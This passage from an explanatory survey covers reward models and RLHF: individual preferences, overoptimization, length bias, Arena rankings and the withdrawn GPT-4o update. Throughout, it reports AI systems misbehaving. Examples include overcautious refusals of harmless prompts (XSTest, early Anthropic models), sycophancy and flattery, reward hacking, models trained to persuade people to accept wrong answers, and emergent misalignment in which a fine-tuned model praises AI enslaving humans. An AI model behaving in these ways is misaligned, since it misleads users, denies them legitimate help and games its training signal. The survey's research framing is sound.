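| Eldagla and colleagues, 2026 | Real people in Community Alignment | 1 |

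*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) simulates raters who either like or dislike each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. When likes for different features are independent, describing the raters takes many dimensions by construction. The paper also uses publicly available reward models as raters. These models agreed so often that the experiment kept only the examples on which at least three of them differed from the majority. Independently built reward models seem to learn much the same overall standard.

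In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) also tested their method on real people. Each of 28 volunteers made 15 comparisons, from which the method estimated their weights. The volunteers then chose between a default answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version adapted to their weights, and picked the adapted version 67% of the time, give or take about 10 points. This is the best evidence here that personal weights are useful, but the adapted answers may simply have been better for most people. Showing volunteers answers adapted to somebody else would have tested this.

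#### Why a null result doesn't settle the matter

The repeated ratings of faces and paintings showed that people have lasting personal tastes, so it would be surprising if they had none about chatbot answers. Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could find such tastes. For invented people with conflicting preferences, a person's own weights were about 40 points more accurate than another person's. When the team added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%.

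These checks could miss real differences between people, because the team defined the invented preferences using the network's own features, and people may differ over something those features don't record. The features came from a reward model already trained to give one score for everybody, and Barreto and colleagues found that reweighting such features for each person did no better than the single score. Their method worked only when it learned the features from data that identified the raters. Training on pooled preferences may remove individual differences from the features, so that no model fitted to them can recover those differences. Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences could exist.

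We may also learn little about a person's weights from comparisons. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simple one-layer network that reads examples of a new person's choices can fail to predict that person's preferences correctly, even with unlimited examples. In their model, giving the network the time each choice took solves the problem, because people decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) addresses the shortage of data by tracking how uncertain each person's weights are.

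An ordinary score still predicts personal preferences better than chance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) attributes this to an overlap between what particular users want and "universal preference heuristics". However, the reward models it tested were far less accurate than is possible with knowledge of the user.

#### Different weights, similar scores

Even the shared direction is not unique. On Community Alignment, the direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted was almost at right angles to the original reward model's (cosine 0.05), yet the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75. This can happen when qualities vary together. If fluent answers are nearly always confident, a score based only on fluency and one based only on confidence will rank answers similarly, although they have no weights in common.

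Comparisons therefore don't determine the exact mixture of qualities in the score. Two reward models could rank ordinary answers the same way, yet one could score a fluent but hesitant answer high and the other score it low. The direction fitted to PRISM also did worse on Community Alignment than the original reward model, so what counted as a shared standard in PRISM only partly carried over to Community Alignment.

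### Helpfulness against harmlessness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes the best-known conflict between qualities combined in the score, in this case helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained on only one of the two did much worse than guessing on the other. This makes sense because a full answer to a dangerous request is helpful but harmful, while a refusal is harmless but unhelpful. A model trained on both sets of comparisons did well on both, and larger models depended less on the exact proportions of the two sets.

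When the company trained chatbots on the combined score, early versions gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users who expressed mild displeasure to seek professional help. Bai and colleagues think training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A chatbot can score well on harmful requests just by recognizing and declining them, which is much easier to learn than giving good answers to thousands of different questions.

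The data made this worse because, in conversations meant to provoke harmful behaviour, crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two replies to continue the conversation. The dataset therefore contained many bad replies but few excellent ones, such as a tactful explanation of why a request was dangerous. The researchers reduced the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

A score that is right on clear cases can still favour caution on unclear ones. Suppose a good answer to a harmless question scores 3 and a refusal 0, while for a harmful question the answer scores −3 and the refusal 3. If the reward model treats an ambiguous question as 40% likely to be harmful and averages the scores, the answer gets 0.6 and the refusal 1.2. The chatbot then learns to refuse a question that is probably harmless.

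#### Two scores instead of one

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators choose the more helpful answer without regard to harm, then separately choose the less harmful one. The annotators agreed on 69% of the helpfulness judgements and 67% of the harmlessness judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Some disagreement about which answer is better overall may therefore come from annotators weighing helpfulness and harmlessness differently, even when they agree on each.

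The team fitted a reward r to helpfulness and a cost c to harmfulness, then trained the policy to maximize average reward while keeping average cost below a limit. In effect, the policy trains on r − λc, where the weight λ rises when average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the team's test prompts fell from 53% to about 2%, and people also rated the answers more helpful. Much of this gain comes from the weak starting point, a small model without any preference training. But the fixed values of λ that the team tried gave worse combinations of helpfulness and safety.

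*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a different rule, which Meta used to train the chatbot of the same name. If a prompt was likely to elicit unsafe answers, or an answer's safety score fell below a threshold, Meta trained the chatbot on the safety score. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. This resembles lexicographic preferences, because no amount of helpfulness makes up for an unsafe answer.

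The separate models brought a clear but uneven gain in accuracy:

| Reward model | Meta's helpfulness comparisons | Meta's safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Meta's safety model was less than 2 points better than its helpfulness model at judging safety and 7 points worse at judging helpfulness. But the helpfulness model, unlike Anthropic's single-criterion models, had also trained on some safety comparisons. A single score fitted to a good mixture of comparisons can therefore judge both qualities almost as well as specialized scores. Meta didn't train a matching chatbot on one combined score, so it is hard to say how much using separate scores improved the final system.

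Separate scores didn't prevent excessive caution either. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them.

In both projects, developers still had to combine two scores into one before training. Keeping the scores separate lets them choose the weight of each openly, or change it during training, instead of letting it depend on the number of comparisons of each kind. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes avoiding such weights by having a jury of personal reward models rank several candidate answers and a voting rule pick the winner. But the voting rule also determines how much each preference counts, and Freedman finds that changing it can substantially alter the outcome.

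### One principle or many

If a model's concepts of good behaviour share a common core, one general instruction might be enough to convey it. Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). In constitutional AI, an AI model compares answers according to written principles, and developers fit a reward model to its choices. The researchers tried one version with principles aimed at particular problems, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, and another with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

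The largest chatbots trained with the general principle became harmless and expressed no interest in power, even though the principle didn't mention power, so a long list of rules was partly unnecessary. But detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm, which we wouldn't expect if "good" were a single quality.

The experiment also shows less about people than about models. An AI system supplied the labels, so the result only requires that system to have a compact idea of what is good for humanity. It probably got that idea in part from earlier human feedback. People given the same instruction might disagree much more, because "best for humanity" is so broad that each of them would have to choose between conflicting values.

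### A general direction from good to bad

A broad principle could work because language models represent many good qualities close together. Several studies have found directions in models' representations that capture such qualities. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the lists of numbers that an OpenAI model produced for pairs of everyday situations. The first component alone identified the more pleasant situation 73.9% of the time, compared with 74.6% for an older model trained on the whole dataset.

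Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for Osgood's dimensions in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. They defined each direction by opposites, such as kind and cruel, and found that words' positions along these directions matched human ratings well. Three dimensions accounted for most of the structure and closely resembled those found in human surveys. When they moved a word along one direction, its position on related directions also changed, in proportion to how closely those directions were aligned with the first. Training that makes answers kinder could similarly change other qualities as a side effect.

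Eldagla and colleagues found that the concepts they examined in a reward model also overlapped. They measured how many independent directions five concepts related to quality span. The result was 1.54, where identical concepts would give 1 and unrelated ones 5. The directions for safety and good values were almost the same, with a cosine of 0.98.

Part of this overlap may come from how the researchers found the directions. They had a language model write pairs of answers that were supposed to differ in only one quality, but a model asked for an unsafe answer may write one that is also wrong or rude. When a second language model wrote the pairs for six concepts, the cosine between each concept's original direction and its new one averaged only 0.67. For repetition it was −0.25, which means the two directions were partly opposed.

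#### When narrow training spreads

Stronger evidence comes from changing a model and watching what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful in some way, such as praising the enslavement of humans by AI, while the original model gave none. Fine-tuning on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a security class. So the cause was something closer to the intention behind the code than to the code itself.

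*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) recounts that Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice about medicine, money and extreme sports. Soligo and colleagues then found similar internal directions in separately fine-tuned models, and suppressing a direction found in one model reduced bad behaviour in others. Several kinds of bad training example therefore seem to change a model in much the same way. If the same is true of good examples, comparisons about a few subjects could improve behaviour in many others, and a small dataset would only need to indicate which direction is better.

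There are several reasons not to treat this path as the direction of the score. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that all the fine-tuned models in the comparison started from the same released model, so similar changes in them don't show that independently trained models would share a direction. Soligo and colleagues had themselves cautioned that the success of one direction doesn't rule out a representation with several dimensions. Models might also share a direction but produce the behaviour with different internal parts, a possibility that *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* examines.

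The direction may also represent a type of character instead of a scale of value. A model that has learned to imitate a malicious adviser will give bad answers on many subjects, because malicious people in its training text do so. This would explain why the user's stated purpose mattered. A score also has to capture much finer differences than the one between good and bad character. Most labelers reject malice, but knowing that doesn't help to choose between a brief answer and a thorough one.

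### Rewards already present in pretrained models

Some researchers argue that pretraining supplies a usable reward as well as the concepts. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat human writing as the behaviour of experts who choose one token after another. They prove that ordinary next-token training solves a version of inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring from someone's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing. This means one can calculate a reward from a model's outputs without any preference data. In their tests, this reward outperformed the common method of asking a language model to judge responses, and sometimes outperformed reward models trained on comparisons.

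The formula gives each token a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability, plus a term for the state before the token, minus the same kind of term for the state after it. If later tokens are not discounted, adding up the rewards for a complete answer cancels the terms for all the intermediate states. The total is the logarithm of the answer's probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it ranks answers to the same prompt by how likely the model was to write them.

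Likelihood under a language model is often a reasonable guide to an answer's quality, since nonsense is unlikely and a good prompt makes good answers more likely. But people often write down misconceptions, so a model can assign them a higher probability than a careful correction. Each additional token also lowers an answer's probability, so ranking by likelihood tends to favour short answers. The network learns from comparisons which kinds of likely text people want.

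*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) offers another kind of evidence that preference training adds little. The team compared each token in a Llama 2 chatbot's answers with the pretrained model's predictions for that position. The pretrained model ranked the chatbot's token first in 78% of positions and among its top three in 92%. The tokens that differed were mostly matters of style, such as greetings, transitions and safety disclaimers.

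Counting changed tokens, however, understates the effect of training. At each position, the pretrained model was given everything the chatbot had written so far, so it only had to continue an answer that had already started correctly. Replacing "Sure" with "Sorry" at the start of an answer changes only one token directly, but it leads to changes in nearly everything that follows. A pretrained model can write either the help or the refusal, but its probabilities reflect how people write rather than which answer this user should get.

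## What happens when systems are trained to raise the score

Training a system to raise the score is a harder test of the score than using it to predict people's choices. Prediction only requires the reward model to compare existing answers, but training reinforces any change that raises the score, including changes that raise it only because the reward model is wrong. If people still prefer the trained system, the score ranks answers usefully even when training can exploit its errors.

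### Gains that people confirm

OpenAI's labelers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Some of this gain comes from an earlier step, in which Ouyang and colleagues trained the model to imitate answers that labelers had written. InstructGPT won 73% of the time against a model that had gone through only that step, a lead of one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. This comparison better measures what training on the score added.

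Labelers who had supplied no comparisons preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its training data.

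These results don't show how much of the gain depended on shared taste. GPT-3 often didn't answer the question at all. When someone asked it what a list in a piece of code was for, it continued with four multiple-choice options. Almost anyone would prefer an actual answer, so training on a score that captured little more than competence could produce a high win rate over GPT-3.

### How far training moves the system

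Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that during much of training, the average score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Doubling the gain therefore required four times the KL divergence.

Their explanation relies on an approximation for small changes. A small change in the policy's probabilities changes the average score in proportion to its size. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so near the starting point it grows with the square of the change, like the height of a bowl near its lowest point. If training uses the change that raises the score most for a given KL divergence, then

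gain ≈ σ√(2 × KL)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores of the starting policy's answers. Bai and colleagues conclude that most of RLHF training stays where this approximation works. They suggest that training in this region may concentrate the model on some of its existing behaviours instead of teaching it new ones.

The same relation can hold even when the change is large, so it is weaker support than it seems for the explanation that one direction of improvement is enough near the start. If the starting policy's scores follow a normal distribution, the best policy for a given KL divergence gains exactly σ√(2 × KL), however large the divergence is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that no policy can gain more than this in a simple model with normally distributed rewards.

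In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. When n is 60,000, the KL divergence is 10 and the formula predicts a gain of 4.5 standard deviations. The true gain is about 4.3 if scores are normally distributed, so the formula is nearly right even for an answer so good that the starting policy would write one like it only about once in 60,000 attempts.

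Whether training stays "near" the starting model also depends on how we measure distance. Bai and colleagues report that the KL divergence was typically below 100. A divergence of 50 over a 250-token answer is only 0.2 per token, which fits the earlier finding that a pretrained model ranks most of a chatbot's tokens first. But 50 is a very large divergence for a whole answer, and the local explanation depends on closeness in features rather than in probabilities.

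The KL penalty can't have done much to keep the policy close to its starting point in this project. Its weight was 0.001, so a divergence of 100 subtracted only 0.1 points from the score, and Bai and colleagues say the penalty may have been unnecessary. The square-root relation is therefore compatible with the local explanation but weak evidence for it. The relation also describes only the score, and people's approval might not rise with the score.

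### When the score rises and approval falls

To test how far the score could be trusted, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and fitted a reward model to each. They trained policies to raise one model's score, then scored the policies' answers with the other model as a check. The two models gave similar scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the model used in training began to score the policies' answers higher than the other did.

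By then, the policy had learned to exploit errors that only one of the models made. This test could not detect errors that both models shared. If labelers in both halves liked confident mistakes, for example, both scores would rise. Crowdworkers also compared versions of the policy, and later versions beat earlier ones less often than the reward model predicted. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones.

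When training raises the score so far that true quality levels off or falls, researchers call it overoptimization. OpenAI's summarization team had observed this with human judges in 2020. It trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths, and labelers compared their summaries with those written by the original posters. Light training improved the summaries, but with much heavier training people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices.

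#### An experiment with an artificial judge

Tracing this decline in detail would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a reward model:

1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score as the truth. They called it the gold reward.
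2. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred.
3. They fitted reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to 90,000 of these labels.
4. They raised the smaller models' scores, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold reward.

The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the score used for training kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

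Best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. This β is separate from the weight of the KL penalty. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the first formula gives these results:

| Best of | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
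|---|---|---|
| 4 answers | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 answers | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 answers | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 answers | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 answers | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing among the first few answers. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-n, which they chose using data for up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

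Random error in the score can't explain the decline. Suppose the score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the gold reward then rises half as much as the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

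Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline or made it smaller. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and had less to gain, but it overoptimized by about the same amount.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. It didn't produce a better policy at any given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), by contrast, well-tuned training with a KL penalty stayed stable and close to the starting policy. Without the penalty, models of three sizes reached similar KL divergences, but only one overoptimized severely. Developers therefore can't set a safe limit based on KL divergence alone.

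The experiment also leaves out disagreement between people, which is what makes it surprising that a single score roughly works. Its gold reward is itself a single score, so the decline shows what goes wrong when a reward model learns one standard imperfectly, and a population of people may not share one standard. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiment also doesn't capture labelers who choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

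#### Later replications

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, the 500-fold increase in data would raise the best achievable gain by only 40%. For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but every version of the result implies steeply diminishing returns.

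They also tried drawing labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit. This is encouraging for scores fitted to human choices, since labelers disagree about as often. But a preference that most labelers share, such as one for flattery, does not cancel out across many comparisons the way random reversals do.

The decline also appears when the judge isn't a reward model. *RePO* (2025) replaced the gold reward with GPT-4's choices between answers and found that a similar formula fitted well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization as consistent across training methods and model sizes. It can begin before the first pass through the training data ends, even in methods that fit the policy directly to comparisons.

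### Repairing the score during training

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the trained policy's answers and refit the reward model. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week. In a controlled test, they trained two policies with about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all used answers from early models, while the second's were one-third from early models and the rest from improved ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the advantage came from which answers people had compared.

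*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this process, again with a reward model in place of people. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

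These results suggest that a score can be useful without being right everywhere. It needs to correctly rank the answers that the current policy writes. When those answers change, developers can replace the score, but this helps only if people still agree on which of the new answers are better.

Other remedies don't require new human judgements. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the way a common training algorithm uses the score. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. If an error puts a bad answer above the average, training pushes it in the wrong direction. They therefore calculate how much the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to change to move an answer across the average:

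Δ = |A| / distance(φ, φ̄)

A is the answer's score minus the group's average, φ is the network's list of numbers for the answer, and φ̄ is the group's average list. Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, but one's list is at distance 1 from the average list and the other's is at distance 5. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1, so the second answer's advantage is more fragile and training gives it less weight. Ono and colleagues report better results than competing methods in most tests, though a larger reward model judged the answers. The method could also give too little weight to good but unusual answers.

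*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model information about the policy's internal state so the reward model can adjust as the policy changes. The paper's example of the problem is a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### What training exploits

An apology is easy to add to any answer. Length, confidence and agreement with the user are also easy to add, and people often reward them.

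#### Length

In OpenAI's summarization project, the trained policies wrote longer summaries than the Reddit posters did. People preferred the best policy's summaries to the posters' about 70% of the time, and about 65% after the team adjusted for length, so length explained some of the gain but not most of it.

The team then asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people still preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time, because it gave length more weight than people did.

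Prasann Singhal and colleagues (2023) found a stronger effect with three other datasets, where much of the improvement in score during RLHF came from longer answers. When they rewarded length alone, training reproduced most of the gains over models that had only imitated examples. Length has nothing to do with values, so outperforming those models can be poor evidence that a score has captured values.

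#### Confidence

People also find it hard to separate how sure an answer sounds from whether it is true, which resembles the halo effect. Tom Hosking and colleagues (2023) varied the assertiveness of model outputs and found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models on questions about long texts and on programming tasks, then asked people with limited time to judge whether the answers were correct. The training made people more likely to approve of the answers but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for programming. The models had become better at persuading people, for example by writing programs that were harder to check.

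Sensible instructions to labelers can also make a model too cautious. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to reward humility about what is known, and InstructGPT, which was trained on those labelers' preferences, sometimes hedged far too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

#### Agreement with the user

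AI researchers call answers sycophantic when they match what a user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested five chatbots from three developers and found sycophancy in all of them. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often apologized and changed a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?"

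To find the cause, the team analysed about 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. A language model described how the answers in each pair differed, and a statistical model estimated how much each difference affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

The team then tested a reward model used in training Anthropic's Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a flattering answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake helpfully usually scored above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer scored higher almost half the time. People also sometimes chose well-written flattery over the truth.

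Not all sycophancy comes from training on comparisons. Some was already present when reinforcement learning began, and choosing answers with the reward model increased some kinds and reduced others. But the study's labelers liked agreement, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would learn to favor it, and a larger model would not remove this error.

### Loss of variety

Training on a single score also makes answers more alike. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with training on example answers. The RLHF models generalized better to unfamiliar prompts, but their repeated answers to the same prompt varied much less.

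The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and this causes some loss of variety. If β is 0.1 and one of two equally likely answers scores 0.5 points higher, the policy gives that answer 99% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same half-point lead means that only 62% of people prefer that answer, so training can almost eliminate an answer that 38% of people prefer.

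*Verbalized Sampling*, a paper from 2025 by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, proposes a further cause that it calls typicality bias. People tend to like familiar text, so part of the score may reward answers simply for being likely. The paper writes the score as

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

where u is the answer's real usefulness and π₀(y | x) is its probability under the original model. Training with a KL penalty then raises each original probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are both 0.1, that power is 2, so an answer that was ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely, even if the two are equally useful.

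To test for the bias, the team examined 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. People tended to rate the more likely answer as more helpful. This fits the theory but doesn't prove a bias, because the more likely answer may also be clearer or more useful in other ways.

The remedy is to change the prompt, for example by asking for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly. The trained model can therefore still produce much of the variety that its usual answers lack.

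### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure in a deployed system occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model praised almost anything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing its release, and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several reward signals, and that this update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to use memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings had probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

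Before the release, automatic evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' response. OpenAI later wrote that the model had flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

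A user who gives a thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer, while a labeler compares two. The user may also be rating praise of their own work, such as a business plan. A paid labeler has less reason to enjoy hearing that a stranger's plan is brilliant. Where the judgements come from can therefore matter as much as how developers fit a score to them.

OpenAI's account doesn't say how much each change contributed, and no outside researcher could repeat the training with one signal removed. An experiment such as Sharma and colleagues' can separate agreement from other qualities, while deployment can reveal failures nobody thought to test for, because millions of people bring their own plans, moods and illnesses to the system. This deployment also showed that a sample of users can approve of an update that many others find disturbing within days.

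### Public chatbot rankings

Developers advertise a high place in Arena's ranking of AI models, so they have a reason to build systems that voters like. The same overoptimization can then affect the ranking, with companies doing the optimizing.

In 2024 Arena's researchers tried to separate style from substance by adding terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ · difference in style)

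Here s is a system's score, and γ holds the estimated effects of length, headings, lists and bold type. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of about 0.25, while the other coefficients were between 0.02 and 0.03. After the correction, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

The corrected ranking may be wrong. Longer answers may win because they contain more useful information, and correcting for length would then remove credit for real quality. We can't tell from votes alone whether voters preferred the extra information or the length itself.

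Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much a system's style can affect its ranking. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for its Maverick model, which put it second. But the version on Arena was an experimental one "optimized for conversationality", and its answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emojis. With the correction for style, it ranked fifth. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when Arena added it. Arena said Meta's reading of its policy did not match what Arena expected from developers, and published more than 2,000 of the votes so that people could see the answers.

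#### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published the same month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued that the ranking favoured large developers. Arena let companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the voting data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Companies can use such data to train models to give answers that voters like.

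Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since 2024, that every developer could use it, and that it helped them find out which version people preferred. Arena also disputed some of the paper's figures and said the paper's simulations did not reflect how the ranking worked.

The dispute is partly about the size of the effect. If 27 versions were equally good and each received 3,000 votes, the luckiest would score about 13 points too high by chance. That is enough to reorder closely ranked systems, but the error would fade with new votes for the released model. Choosing among versions that really differ can produce a larger, lasting gain. Whether that gain is an improvement depends on whether voters' brief judgements reflect what they would want from longer use.

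### How flattery affects the people who prefer it

Two sets of experiments from 2025 show why those judgements can mislead. Myra Cheng and colleagues first compared advice on personal problems from 11 AI models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming somebody.

The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

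Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern with political topics in a study of more than 3,000 people. Talking with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain. They enjoyed this more than talking with a chatbot that challenged them, and they tended to see the sycophantic one as unbiased.

Because both studies assigned participants at random, they show that the chatbot's manner caused the differences, which complaints about GPT-4o could not show. However, the experiments were short, and Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do about a conflict, not whether they later made up. Following people over months of ordinary use would show whether the effects build up or users learn to discount the praise.

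In these studies, people prefer the answers that make them less willing to repair a relationship. Training on a score that predicted their choices perfectly would still push a model toward those answers. This differs from the problem Gao and colleagues measured, where the gold reward fell because a smaller model had learned it imperfectly, so better learning helped.

One possible remedy is to change when people judge. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to give advice in settings such as shopping. Chatbots trained on immediate reactions learned to please customers with misleading claims about products. The team then simulated what would happen after each conversation. They still trained chatbots on preferences, but collected those preferences only once the consequences were visible. These chatbots served people's actual goals better.

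## What the score leaves unexplained

People who judge advice after seeing its consequences can choose differently from when they first read it, even though their goals haven't changed. So a choice depends on what a person values, but also on which question they think they are answering, what they can see, and what they believe about what they can't see. A score can predict choices well without separating these influences.

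### Reward or regret

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people compare some quantity. For sequences of actions, developers usually assume this quantity is the reward collected along the way. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested an alternative called regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available behaviour.

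Their participants watched a delivery van move around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, and some squares held coins or roadblocks. The team taught participants these amounts, let them drive the van, and then showed each of them 40 to 50 pairs of short clips and asked which clip in each pair they preferred. After dropping people who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

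The regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [reward collected + V(end)]

where V is the most the van could still earn from a given square. Suppose a van starts ten moves from its destination on ordinary road. If it drives two squares closer, it spends $2 and has eight moves left, so its regret is 0. If it drives two squares away, it also spends $2 but has twelve moves left, so its regret is $4. A model based on reward predicts that people will split evenly between the two clips, while a model based on regret predicts that most will prefer the first.

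The regret model fitted people's choices better than the reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. Neither model predicted individual choices well, since these losses mean that they typically gave the option a person chose a probability of only about 57% and 54%. But among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, people still tended to favour the van that ended up in a better position. The study used one artificial task, and its participants knew the payoffs, unlike people who label chatbot answers.

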